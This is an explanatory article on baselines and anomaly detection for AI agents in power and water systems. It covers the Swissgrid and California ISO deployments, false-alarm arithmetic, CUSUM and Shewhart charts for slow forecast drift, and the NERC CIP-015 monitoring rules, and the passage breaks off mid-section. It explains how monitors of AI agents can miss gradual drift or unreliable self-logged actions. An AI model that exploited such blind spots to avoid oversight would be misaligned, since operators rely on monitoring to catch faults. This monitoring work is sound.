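# Behavioural baselines and anomaly detection for AI agents in critical infrastructure

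## AI agents in infrastructure and how a baseline works

A behavioural baseline is a recorded or learned description of how a system normally behaves. Anomaly detection compares new behaviour with that description and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Engineers have long used the method on pumps, turbines and computer networks. It is now also used to monitor AI agents, software to which some power companies and public services have begun to delegate decisions. The method can flag harmless behaviour and miss harm that builds up without a noticeable departure from normal.

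An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to decide on actions and carry them out with limited human intervention. The model may be a small one that engineers trained on data from a single plant, or a large language model, the kind of text-trained model that powers ChatGPT. Cyber security agencies of five countries describe a language-model agent as a model connected to external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*). A tool call is the agent's request for a program or service outside its model to do something, such as run a database query or a command. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's steps and tool calls in one task.

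Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. Engineers usually describe it as the lower levels of a layered framework called the Purdue Model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts AI applications by the model's levels. Level 0 holds the field devices, which are sensors that measure and actuators that move things, and these mostly supply data to AI. Level 1 holds local controllers, the small rugged computers that open a valve or start a motor. Some modern controllers run a lightweight pre-trained model that spots local anomalies or balances load. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and screens through which staff follow one process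 or production line, with models that look for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements, as well as models that forecast maintenance needs or recommend actions to staff. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the agencies place language models and AI agents, which may use data exported from the plant.

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), and they want operators to limit active control by any AI without a person in the loop. Some operators have given their software more autonomy than the agencies recommend.

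### One system that acts and one that advises

Swissgrid (2026), the company that runs the Swiss transmission grid, uses an AI system called Optimizer Autopilot to activate control energy automatically. Swissgrid buys this energy at short notice to cover the gap when generation or consumption departs from its schedule, because the two must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. The system forecasts how much control energy the grid is about to need, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. Control-room staff keep an overview and regularly check the results.

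The tool began as several master's theses and became a decision aid. The control room hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise usage. Between January and May 2025, the company put the fully automatic version into live operation. Swissgrid's *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026) reports that procurement costs, excluding the power reserve and some shared costs, fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025. It attributes the fall mainly to the combination of better procurement processes and the Autopilot, but it is unclear how much is due to the software. Lower costs are in any case weak evidence that an agent is behaving soundly, because it could also save money by leaving a thinner margin.

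The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), the largest of the organisations that balance electricity supply and demand in the state, has a system that advises staff on requests to take transmission lines and generators out of service for maintenance. Staff verify every request because a wrong or incomplete one can cause trouble on the live grid. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot with the supplier OATI in which several cooperating language-model agents look up past requests and operating procedures, flag anomalies in new requests and recommend next steps. Operators make the final decision. Mainzer (2025), in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, still called the system a pilot at the end of 2025. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, gives the supplier's account from a 2026 engineering conference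 that the system is now in production and processes more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. He estimates that reviewing each day of outages takes around 40 hours of analyst time.

The difference between acting and advising matters for monitoring, though perhaps less than it first appears. An agent that acts can do damage before anyone looks, but one that advises can also do damage by failing to flag a faulty request. If reviewers come to rely on the nightly report, they will check unflagged requests more quickly than they did before the tool existed. Khuhro reports that when someone at the conference asked how to test for events that a model misses, the panel recommended benchmarking the model against classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. However, people become a weaker defence as their trust in the tool grows.

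### Three places to watch

A monitor can watch the physical process, the network traffic, or the agent's own outputs and actions.

Process readings such as pressure, flow, voltage and frequency are useful because they show trouble whatever its cause, whether an agent's bad decision or a cracked pipe, but they tend to show it late. Industrial processes also contain other controls that hold these readings steady, which can hide an agent's mistakes for a long time.

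Network traffic shows which machines exchange messages, how often, over which protocols and with what kinds of command. A monitor that tracks these patterns can flag an agent that contacts a controller for the first time, or an intruder who uses the agent's credentials from another machine. It will miss a wrong value in a well-formed message sent between the usual machines at the usual hour, unless it also reads the value and compares it with an estimate of what it should be.

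ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to monitor the agent's own outputs and actions, including its forecasts, its recommendations, the settings it sends and, for a language-model agent, its tool calls and uses of memory. Anomalies can be detected earliest here, and if actions need approval, a monitor can stop one before it takes effect. But an agent that handles varied tasks has a wide range of normal behaviour, and a model update can change that range suddenly. Records that the agent writes about itself are also less reliable than records from the software that executes its requests, because a malfunctioning agent can log its own actions incorrectly.

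Suppose an agent in a system like Swissgrid's starts to call up slightly too much control energy every hour. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the company first uses a reserve that has to be called up, and keeps a second, automatic reserve for critical situations. The automatic reserve would tend to offset the surplus, so the frequency would barely move, and network traffic would look the same as before. To find the fault, operators would have to compare the energy the agent ordered with what the grid turned out to need. By contrast, an intruder sending commands in the agent's name would be detectable in the network traffic but not in the agent's own record.

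### Building a baseline, step by step

Another hypothetical agent, at a waterworks, sets pump speeds to keep a reservoir between two levels at the lowest electricity cost.

The engineers first choose which signals to monitor. Reservoir level, flow, pressure and power draw describe the process. Speed commands, pump starts per hour and the data the agent requests describe the agent. A good way to choose is to list the failures that people fear and work out which signal would change first in each case. For a worn pump, electricity per cubic metre of water is a better signal than total electricity, which also rises and falls with demand. Each added signal brings its own false alarms. Fifty signals read once a minute produce 72,000 readings a day, and if one in a thousand normal readings triggers an alarm, the staff get 72 alarms a day when nothing is wrong.

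Next they collect data from a period they believe was normal, though nobody can be certain. If a pump was already wearing out in those months, the wear becomes part of the baseline, as would a fault in the agent. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking maintenance records and incident logs and removing doubtful stretches. The period also has to be long enough to include normal variation. Outage requests at the California ISO peak in spring and autumn, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, so a baseline built there from July's data alone could make an ordinary October look abnormal. A new agent has no history. A trial phase in which it only makes recommendations, as Swissgrid's tool did at first, is a good time to gather one, because each recommendation can be compared with what an experienced person did in the same situation.

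Baselines also need to be separated by operating mode. During start-up, pressures swing and pumps draw far more current than they do an hour later. During maintenance, half the signals read zero. In a storm, inflow may be several times the usual level, and an agent that is working properly will do things it never does in fair weather. A single baseline for all these modes has to be so wide that a serious fault on a quiet day falls within it. The usual remedy is a separate baseline for each mode, with the mode taken from the plant's schedule or from a signal that the agent cannot change. This works for common modes, but a plant that has two severe storms a year has very little data from which to learn what a normal storm looks like, so its staff have to rely on fixed limits and their own attention in such rare modes.

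Once the modes are separated, a model of normal behaviour can predict each signal from the others, for example the power draw from flow and pump speed. The residual is the difference between the model's prediction and the value in the sensor data or logs. Dividing the size of the residual by its usual spread gives an anomaly score, so a score of 4 means the reading is four times as far from the prediction as is typical. The threshold is the score above which an alarm goes off. It is best set by holding back part of the normal data, computing the scores there, and picking the value that only a tolerable share of them exceeds. If that share is 0.1% and the engineers held back 10,000 observations, the threshold is the score that just ten of them exceed. Because ten is a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.18%. The rate will also be higher than the test suggested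 if normal behaviour changes from one year to the next, as it generally does.

The fifth decision is what an alarm triggers. The system can log the alarm, notify someone, hold the agent's next action until a person approves it, or take the agent out of control and hand over to conventional automation. The stronger responses make sense where a wrong action would do serious harm and a pause would do little. At the water works, the agent can stop for an hour because the reservoir holds enough water to keep supplying customers. A grid has no such buffer, so whoever stops an agent that balances supply and demand must have something else ready to take over at once. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need at that moment.

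Finally, someone has to decide when to relearn the baseline. As plants and demand change and suppliers update their models, an old baseline gradually causes more false alarms. Relearning it, which engineers call re-baselining, fixes this but can hide gradual faults. Suppose a pump wears so that its electricity use per cubic metre rises each week by 0.5% of the original value, and the alarm goes off at 5% above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alarm goes off after ten weeks. If the software instead relearns the baseline every four weeks from the average of the previous four, each new baseline includes some of the wear, so the gap never exceeds about 3% and the alarm never goes off. Re-baselining after a known change, such as a new pump or a model update, is safer than doing it on a fixed schedule. It also helps to keep the old baselines and have a person compare each new one with the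 first before accepting it.

### Written rules, limit alarms and learned baselines

Normal behaviour can be defined by a learned baseline, a written rule or a limit alarm. Written rules and limit alarms are older and simpler than learned baselines. In a written rule, a person states what may happen. For example, a rule might say that this agent may send commands only to the six pump controllers and may not start any pump more than four times an hour. A limit alarm fires when a single value leaves a fixed engineering range, such as when pressure in the main goes above 8 bar.

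With both, everyone knows what an alarm means. If the agent contacts a seventh controller, it has broken the rule, and no statistical judgement is needed. Neither method needs a clean period of data, and neither changes when the agent's behaviour changes. Their weakness is that they cover only the problems somebody anticipated. At the water works, a power draw of 90 kilowatts, the flow and the pump speed may each be well within the permitted range, yet the combination is wrong because a healthy pump would need only 78 kilowatts for that flow. A limit alarm on a single value cannot detect this, but a model that has learned how the three values relate can detect it immediately.

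A learned baseline measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is, not how harmful it is. It can give a high anomaly score to an agent that responds correctly to a burst main, and a low one to an agent that has made the same mistake since the baseline period began. Replacing the 8-bar limit with a learned one would therefore be unwise. The 8-bar limit is based on what the pipe can withstand, whereas a learned limit could rise as pressures gradually increased, even though the pipe was no stronger. A sensible arrangement keeps the existing rules and limits and uses the learned baseline within them to detect problems before a limit is reached.

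### False alarms and rare harm

The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of normal observations that raise an alarm. The alarm budget is the false-alarm rate, set in advance, that staff can handle. If a control room can properly investigate five alarms a day and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the budget is 0.05%, and the threshold should be based on that figure. Detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the first alarm it causes. For the worn pump with the fixed baseline, it was ten weeks.

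There is a trade-off between raising alarms quickly and avoiding false ones. If the software waits for three odd readings in a row before it raises an alarm, most false alarms disappear, but every real one comes at least two readings later. With one reading a minute, that delay hardly matters for a worn pump but could matter a good deal for an agent that opens breakers.

The base rate is how often harmful behaviour occurs among everything monitored, and it affects a detector's usefulness more than people tend to expect. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one action in 100,000 is harmful, about one harmful action occurs every ten days. A very good detector might catch 99% of harmful actions and raise false alarms on only 0.1% of normal ones. Over those ten days, it would probably catch the harmful action, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms, or ten a day. Only about 1% of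 the alarms reaching the control room would be true.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for the probability of a cause given the evidence. The chance that an action is harmful, given that it raised an alarm, is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098.

If each alarm takes twenty minutes to investigate, staff spend over three hours a day on alarms and about 33 hours for every harmful action they find. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 times out of 100, and a tired person will eventually start doing so. The 2025 principles list alarm errors among the risks of AI in OT because they distract staff and can lead to further human error. In their advice on monitoring, CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. If every alarm automatically stopped the agent, it would stop ten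 times a day without good reason, and the operator would probably switch off the monitor before switching off the agent.

Raising the catch rate above 99% would hardly help, because the detector already misses only one harmful action in about 1,000 days. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters much more, as the table shows for the same agent with the catch rate held at 99%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
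|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 50% |

The table makes the detector look better than it would be in practice, because raising the threshold suppresses true alarms as well as false ones. If lowering the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% also cut the catch rate to 50%, about 5% of alarms would be true, and the control room would miss a harmful action about every twenty days. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmful actions do.

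An easier way to improve the odds that an alarm is true is to monitor fewer actions. Perhaps only 500 of the 10,000 daily actions, including all the harmful ones, can change the physical process, and the rest are look-ups and reports. A detector with the same two rates that watches only those 500 would raise one false alarm every two days, and about one alarm in six would be true. Leaving out actions that cannot do harm raises the base rate, but the engineers must be right about which actions those are.

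Such calculations depend on a base rate, which nobody knows for a newly installed agent, and a catch rate. A catch rate of 99% usually comes from a test with faults that the testers planted, which may be easier to spot than faults that arise on their own. The example also counts harmful actions one by one, but an agent whose forecasts get a little worse every week may never take a single action that anyone would call harmful. Detection delay is a more informative measure for that kind of failure.

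## A maintenance forecaster whose predictions drift slowly

CISA and its partners illustrate their monitoring advice with a system that could fail in this gradual way. It forecasts how long equipment will be out of service so that maintenance staff can plan repairs. It has read-only access to plant data, so it can recommend a repair but cannot start or stop anything. The agencies suggest monitoring it with statistical process control, a set of charting methods that factories have long used to detect changes in a production line. Here the charts would be used to look for outliers among the predicted downtimes. The agencies leave the choice of chart to the operator, and when forecasts drift slowly, that choice can change how long the drift takes to detect by several weeks.

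### What the agencies advise

The advice starts with an inventory of every AI component and whatever else depends on it. Operators should log each component's inputs and outputs and establish a known good state, a reference for safe behaviour that helps them decide when to repair the system or restore it from a backup. For a forecaster, the reference could be the approved version of the model, a few months of input data and the forecasts the model made from that data. Staff could then feed the old inputs to the current model. If the new forecasts differ from the originals, somebody has changed the model or the software around it. If they match but today's forecasts still look odd, the cause is in the new data, which may reflect a fouled sensor or a machine that really is wearing out.

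The agencies also want safe operating bounds that reveal drift, harmful model changes and security risks. They expect drift because a model can lose accuracy when its input data differs from its training data, which a change in the production process may cause.

The AI's log entries should carry an identity distinct from those of people and machines. Maintenance planners correct forecasts they think are wrong, and if the corrected values enter the log under the AI's name, the chart tracks a mixture of the model's errors and the planners' corrections. A drifting model would then look steady for as long as the planners kept fixing its output.

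CISA and its partners also tell operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant switches from AI back to conventional automation or manual work. This is easy to arrange for a maintenance forecaster, because staff can return to servicing each machine after a set number of running hours. They will service some machines too early, but the plant will keep running. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists milder responses, including recalibration, an audit and the suspension of a single feature.

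### Two control charts

A control chart plots a number over time and raises an alarm according to a fixed rule. Suppose the forecaster predicts every morning how many hours of downtime a group of pumps will need over the coming month. During a trusted baseline period, the forecasts averaged 40 hours, with a standard deviation (s) of 4 hours.

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single value lies more than 3 s from the mean, which here is below 28 or above 52 hours. If the forecasts are normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside those limits by chance. On average, that is one false alarm every 370 observations, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains, or about one a year for a daily forecast.

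The Shewhart chart ignores everything except the latest value. As Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026), this works well for large, abrupt changes but wastes the evidence that a small, lasting change leaves in a run of values. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds that evidence up. It first turns each forecast into a score z, its distance above the baseline mean in units of s, so that a forecast of 42 hours scores 0.5. It then updates a running total

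C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and alarms when C exceeds a threshold h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

For example, forecasts of 43, 45, 39, 46 and 44 hours score 0.75, 1.25, −0.25, 1.5 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each score and adding up the results gives running totals of 0.25, 1, 0.25, 1.25 and 1.75. All five forecasts are well below the Shewhart limit of 52 hours, but another week at 44 hours would take the total past 5.

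Subtracting k keeps the total near zero in normal times. Without it, the total would wander away from zero even if nothing were wrong, because random deviations do not cancel exactly. The floor at zero prevents a long normal period from pushing the total far below zero, where a later fault would first have to bring it back up. The formula catches only upward changes, so people usually run a mirror-image sum alongside it to catch downward ones.

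JMP, a maker of statistics software, compares how many values each chart needs on average before it alarms. Converted into hours and days for this forecaster, the figures are:

| Sudden shift in the forecasts | Shewhart: average days to alarm | CUSUM: average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 hour (0.25 s) | 281 | 139 |
| 2 hours (0.5 s) | 155 | 38 |
| 3 hours (0.75 s) | 82 | 17 |
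| 4 hours (1 s) | 44 | 10 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of 1 s about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it raises slightly fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is better suited to much bigger jumps. Bourazas shows that it is the best possible chart for a sudden shift of 6 s (24 hours here) and notes that people often run both charts together. The agencies' example describes looking for outliers, which is what a Shewhart chart does, so an operator who took the wording literally would pick the weaker chart for small changes.

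### Slow drift against a fixed baseline

All these figures assume that the forecasts jump to a new level and stay there. The best-known argument for the CUSUM chart makes the same assumption. It is a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift faster. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) notes that the proof holds for a shift of 2k, which is 1 s at the usual setting. The proof does not cover a shift that starts at zero and grows.

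Suppose a sensor on the pumps slowly fouls, the model treats the changed readings as wear, and the forecasts climb by 0.1 hours a day. The baseline stays fixed at 40 hours, so the bias grows by r = 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025 s a day.

It helps to ignore the random scatter at first. For 20 days the bias is no more than k, or 2 hours, so the total stays at zero (k ÷ r = 0.5 ÷ 0.025 = 20). From then on, the daily score exceeds k by 0.025, then 0.05, then 0.075, and the total grows roughly with the square of time. After u more days it stands at about r × u² ÷ 2, which reaches h when u = √(2h ÷ r) = √(10 ÷ 0.025) = 20. The alarm therefore comes after about

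k ÷ r + √(2h ÷ r) = 20 + 20 = 40 days,

when the forecasts are 4 hours too high. On the same assumption, the Shewhart chart would stay silent until the bias reached 12 hours, after 120 days.

Real forecasts scatter, which brings the alarm forward because a biased forecast needs a smaller random error to cross a limit. The chance that a given day's forecast falls outside the Shewhart limits is 0.27% at the start, 2.3% on day 40 and 4% on day 50. The cumulative chance of an alarm passes 50% at around day 50, when the bias is 5 hours. For the CUSUM chart, a similar calculation using the run-length formula that Bourazas gives puts this point at about day 32, when the bias is 3.2 hours.

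Published figures support the estimate. *Package 'spc'*, Knoth's manual for a program that calculates run lengths, lists averages for a CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and a slightly higher threshold. The chart needs 61.8 observations at a drift of 0.01 s per observation and 21.6 at 0.05 s, and the forecaster's 0.025 s lies between the two. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon compared several charts under steady drift in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991). The nearest of their results that Knoth lists is for a drift of 0.024 s, where the Shewhart chart took 54 observations on average. Adding a rule that also alarms when four out of five values lie well to the same side of the centre line cut this to 41. A chart of a moving average that gives recent values more weight took 32, with the same false-alarm rate as the plain Shewhart chart. An operator can therefore catch this kind of drift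 about three weeks sooner by choosing a chart that combines evidence over time.

A drift ten times slower, at 0.01 hours a day, is harder to deal with. Without scatter, the CUSUM chart takes 200 + 63 = 263 days to raise an alarm, and the bias by then is 2.6 hours. With scatter, an alarm becomes more likely than not by about day 135, when the bias is only 1.4 hours. An alarm that early is hard to confirm, because staff must find a 1.4-hour error in forecasts that vary by 4 hours from day to day, and even the average of the last 30 forecasts is uncertain by about 0.7 hours. They could easily dismiss the alarm as false. The Shewhart chart has an even chance of raising an alarm by about day 185, but it would have the same chance by about day 256 with no drift, so its alarm is weak evidence of drift.

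| | Drift of 0.1 hours a day | Drift of 0.01 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, no scatter | day 40, bias 4 hours | day 263, bias 2.6 hours |
| CUSUM, with scatter (even odds) | day 32, bias 3.2 hours | day 135, bias 1.4 hours |
| Shewhart, no scatter | day 120, bias 12 hours | day 1,200, bias 12 hours |
| Shewhart, with scatter (even odds) | day 50, bias 5 hours | day 185, bias 1.9 hours |

### Choosing the settings

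A smaller k detects slow drift somewhat sooner. Knoth lists results by Zou and colleagues for three CUSUM charts with equal false-alarm rates and k set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At a drift of 0.001 s per observation, the charts needed 231, 275 and 317 observations respectively to detect it. At 0.05 s, their results differed by about one observation at most. More elaborate designs are not necessarily better. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* finds that a plain CUSUM chart can nearly match one fed with a moving average when the shift is present from the start, and can beat it in the worst case.

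The threshold h strongly affects how often false alarms occur but has little effect on how long it takes to catch a drift. A common choice is h = 4, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies such charts to machine-learning systems. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would bring the forecaster's 40-day alarm forward by two days, but false alarms would come every 168 days on average instead of every 465.

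Raising the threshold is a better trade-off, especially for an operator with many machines. A plant with 200 forecasters, each with its own pair of CUSUM charts, would get about 157 false alarms a year at h = 5. If each forecaster drifts once in five years, the plant would also get 40 true alarms a year, so about one alarm in five would be true. At h = 7, false alarms fall to about 21 a year and two alarms in three are true, while the detection delay grows from 40 days to 44. CISA and its partners ask for this comparison between false positives and the base rate, and here it suggests that the textbook threshold is too low for a plant of that size.

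Once an alarm goes off, staff need to know how long the forecasts have been wrong. Bourazas explains that the usual estimate of the starting point is the observation just after the total last stood at zero. This makes sense for a sudden shift but is too late for a drift. In the calculation without scatter, the total leaves zero on day 21, so staff who recheck only the recommendations made since then will miss the first 20 days, or the first 200 if the drift is ten times slower. The errors in that period are small, but anyone using the logs to find the cause, such as the date a supplier changed a sensor, would look in the wrong month.

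### Complications in real data

The run lengths above assume that each day's scatter is independent of the day before. That is unlikely here, because two forecasts made a day apart for the coming month use nearly the same data. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM chart designed to raise one false alarm in 200 observations raises one in 38 if half of each deviation carries over to the next observation. The standard remedy is to predict each forecast from the previous one and chart the residuals. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal, because the prediction absorbs part of the drift. With the same carryover, the residuals drift only about 58% as fast as the forecasts, relative to the spread of each, and the delay without scatter rises from 40 days to 61.

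The baseline figures of 40 and 4 hours are estimates from a limited number of days. Knoth gives an example for the weighted moving-average chart in which engineers estimate the mean and the spread from 20 samples of five measurements each. The median time to the first false alarm is then 73 samples, compared with 140 if they had known the true values.

A more basic difficulty is that the chart tracks the forecasts, whereas the staff care about whether the forecasts are right. If the pumps really are wearing out, a sound forecaster will predict more downtime each week and set off the alarm. A forecaster that has got stuck and predicts about 40 hours whatever the sensors measure will not, even while the pumps fail. (Its forecasts would probably vary less than before, which a separate chart of their spread could pick up.)

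Operators have to chart the difference between predicted and actual downtime to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The actual figure for a monthly forecast arrives a month later, so the 40-day alarm would come at about day 70. Staff also change the outcome when they act on a forecast. If they replace a bearing because the model predicted trouble, nobody learns whether the trouble would have come. The training advice from CISA and its partners includes a quicker check, in which staff compare AI output with other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A technician with a vibration meter could discover in an afternoon that the pumps are fine and the forecasts are wrong, but someone would first need a reason to send the technician.

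These delays seem long compared with what operators might expect of such a system. In a separate, fictional business case, the agencies set the goal of detecting generator failures 30 days in advance. If a forecaster with that job began to drift, its monitor could easily take more than 30 days to detect the drift.

### If the forecaster could act

With a read-only system, a late alarm leads to some badly timed repairs. CISA and its partners advise more caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

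Suppose the forecaster also sets the service schedule, without a planner's approval. The dangerous drift is now downward, because low forecasts lead the software to postpone servicing. The detection delays are the same as before, but the CUSUM alarm now comes from the mirror-image sum. Suppose too that the engineers expect a pump to fail once the forecasts are 6 hours too low. At a drift of 0.1 hours a day, that happens on day 60. A CUSUM alarm on day 32 leaves four weeks to find the cause and return to fixed service intervals. A Shewhart alarm on day 50 leaves ten days. The chance of no alarm by day 60 is roughly 30% for the Shewhart chart and about 2% for the CUSUM chart.

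The drift that takes longest to detect is not the most dangerous one. Without scatter, the bias at the moment of the CUSUM alarm is

s × (k + √(2hr)),

which comes to 2.6 hours for a drift of 0.01 hours a day, 4 hours for 0.1 and 8.3 hours for a full hour a day. Slow drift takes months to detect but has not moved the forecasts far by then. With a margin of 6 hours, any drift faster than 0.4 hours a day does its damage before the alarm. A single sudden error of 30 hours would be different again, because both charts would catch it the same day. The awkward cases are the ones in between, which take a week or two to reach the point of failure.

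If the margin were only 1 hour, even the slowest of these drifts would probably use it up before either chart raised an alarm. Engineers therefore need to estimate the margin before they can judge whether a chart is good enough, and for many processes that estimate will be rough. They also have to allow time to respond, and a process that can become harmful within minutes needs an automatic fallback.

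A fixed limit on what the software may do avoids much of this. If a separate controller schedules a service for every pump after at most 4,000 running hours, drift in the forecasts cannot delay the service beyond that limit. Where AI is changing control logic, CISA and its partners recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that give a person the chance to intervene.

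### Fixed limits or learned thresholds

However, the agencies write that as operators' processes mature, software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection of increasingly sophisticated ..." A setpoint here is a value that an engineer has fixed in advance. The remark is open to dispute, partly because it could mean either adding anomaly detection to the fixed limits or replacing them.

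The case for the shift is that fixed limits are poor at catching subtle faults. If the operator had set an alarm for any forecast above 60 hours, a drift of 0.1 hours a day would take 200 days to trigger it, ignoring scatter, which is five times as long as with the CUSUM chart. Lowering the limit to 46 hours would catch the drift sooner, but about 7% of normal forecasts would then raise an alarm. That is two a month from a single forecaster, and a few dozen forecasters would produce more alarms than anyone would read.

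There is also a case for letting the baseline itself adapt. CISA and its partners recommend that operators keep refining their models with new plant data, which may change the forecasts each time. If an update corrected an old error and raised the average forecast from 40 to 43 hours, a CUSUM chart with the old baseline would alarm after about 17 days even though the system had improved. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learn from their environment and concluded that monitoring them requires adaptive charts, because a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning. Xie cites their work and suggests that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn, drift or face changing inputs.

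The main counterargument comes from the same work, in which Helm and colleagues also showed, in theory and in simulation, that an adaptive chart misses an agent that departs from normal slowly enough. They conjecture, without proof, that every monitor faces this trade-off. Their agents were simulated, but the worn pump at the water works is an everyday example of the same problem, because each new baseline absorbed its wear.

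Fixed limits are easier to justify to an inspector than learned ones, because the engineer who chose 4,000 hours can point to bearing tests or the manufacturer's manual. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure and that AI decisions can be hard to explain in an audit. A detector built on machine learning would have the same weaknesses, and it could also drift, so the operator would have a second model to monitor. Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell anomaly detection, are among the companies that contributed to the guidance. The remark may still be right, but the agencies offer no data to support it.

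Whether the shift makes sense depends largely on what the threshold is for. It makes sense for the read-only forecaster, because a bad threshold there leads at worst to a poor maintenance plan, and the CUSUM chart detects drift weeks or months earlier than any usable fixed limit. If the forecaster sets the schedule itself, the limit on running hours should stay, for the same reason as the 8-bar limit on pressure in the water main. Even on the broadest reading, the agencies are writing about software thresholds, so a relief valve or a hardwired trip would stay in place.

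They do not define what counts as a mature process either. A reasonable test would be to run the chart alongside the existing limits for a year or two and compare what each caught, how early, and with how many false alarms. But a forecaster that drifts once in five years will probably not drift during the trial, so engineers would have to add artificial drifts to recorded data, at several speeds, and replay it through the chart. That would give a fair estimate of the detection delay for drifts as steady as the artificial ones.

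## Network monitoring rules for the North American power grid

CISA and its partners can only recommend monitoring, but from October 2028 companies that run the most important parts of the US power grid will have to monitor the networks inside their control centres. Regulators designed the rule to catch intruders, but the monitors can also record the commands an AI agent sends to grid equipment, because the agent uses the same networks.

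### From the perimeter to the inside

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, approves them and can order changes. The older standards protect an electronic security perimeter, the border around a control system's network. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the standards, explains in *Preparing for Internal Network Security Monitoring* (2023) that operators had to monitor only the traffic that crosses this border. An intruder who gets past the firewall, or a supplier's technician with a valid login, can then move from machine to machine without crossing it again.

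Internal network security monitoring means collecting and examining the traffic between machines inside the protected zone, known as east-west traffic. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (Order 887, 2023) directed NERC to write a standard for it. Under the standard, operators should develop baselines of their internal traffic; detect unauthorised activity, connections, devices and software; and identify anomalies with a high level of confidence, which includes logging the traffic and making it hard for an intruder to erase the evidence.

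NERC's board approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-1, in May 2024. FERC approved it in June 2025 in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), or Order 907, but found it too narrow because it did not cover systems outside the perimeter. These can include firewalls, login servers and the computers that control door locks and badge readers. An intruder who takes over a login server can enter the control network as a trusted user. FERC gave NERC twelve months to extend the standard to these systems.

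Five trade associations objected that the extension would strain budgets and staff, and that the additional traffic would bring more false alarms and tire analysts, but FERC went ahead with it. IESO, Ontario's grid operator, reports in its *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2026) that NERC's board adopted the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026. *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), from Dragos, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, dates FERC's approval to 10 August. The American Public Power Association also reports the approval, which NERC announced a week later.

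### Which systems, and by when

The standards apply to what NERC calls BES cyber systems, the computers and controllers whose failure could affect the bulk electric system (BES) within 15 minutes. The bulk electric system is roughly the large power plants and the high-voltage grid. NERC sorts the cyber systems into high, medium and low impact. The monitoring rules cover all high-impact systems, but they cover medium-impact systems only if a machine outside their perimeter can reach them over a routable network, such as one that uses internet protocols.

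NERC's *CIP-015-1* exempts low-impact systems, most equipment on local distribution networks, systems already covered by the US nuclear regulator's cyber security rules, and the links between separate perimeters. Operators also don't have to collect data from serial lines or from the analogue circuits that connect many sensors, so part of the path between a controller and the equipment it controls can stay unmonitored.

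The 2028 and 2030 dates below come from *Internal Network Security Monitoring* (Georgoulis, 2026), a briefing from the regional body for Texas. The dates for the extension come from Dragos.

| Deadline | Where monitoring must be in place |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Inside the perimeter at control centres with high-impact systems or externally reachable medium-impact ones |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems that belong to those control centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
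| 1 October 2030 | All other externally reachable medium-impact systems, such as those at substations and power plants |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems that belong to those other sites |

These are US dates. Ontario had yet to set its own when IESO published its notice in July 2026.

### What requirement R1 demands

Requirement R1 is the core of both versions, and its three parts are worded the same in both. Part 1.1 requires operators to set up network data feeds that capture connections, devices and communications, and to choose those feeds with a "risk-based rationale". Operators can leave out traffic if they can justify doing so.

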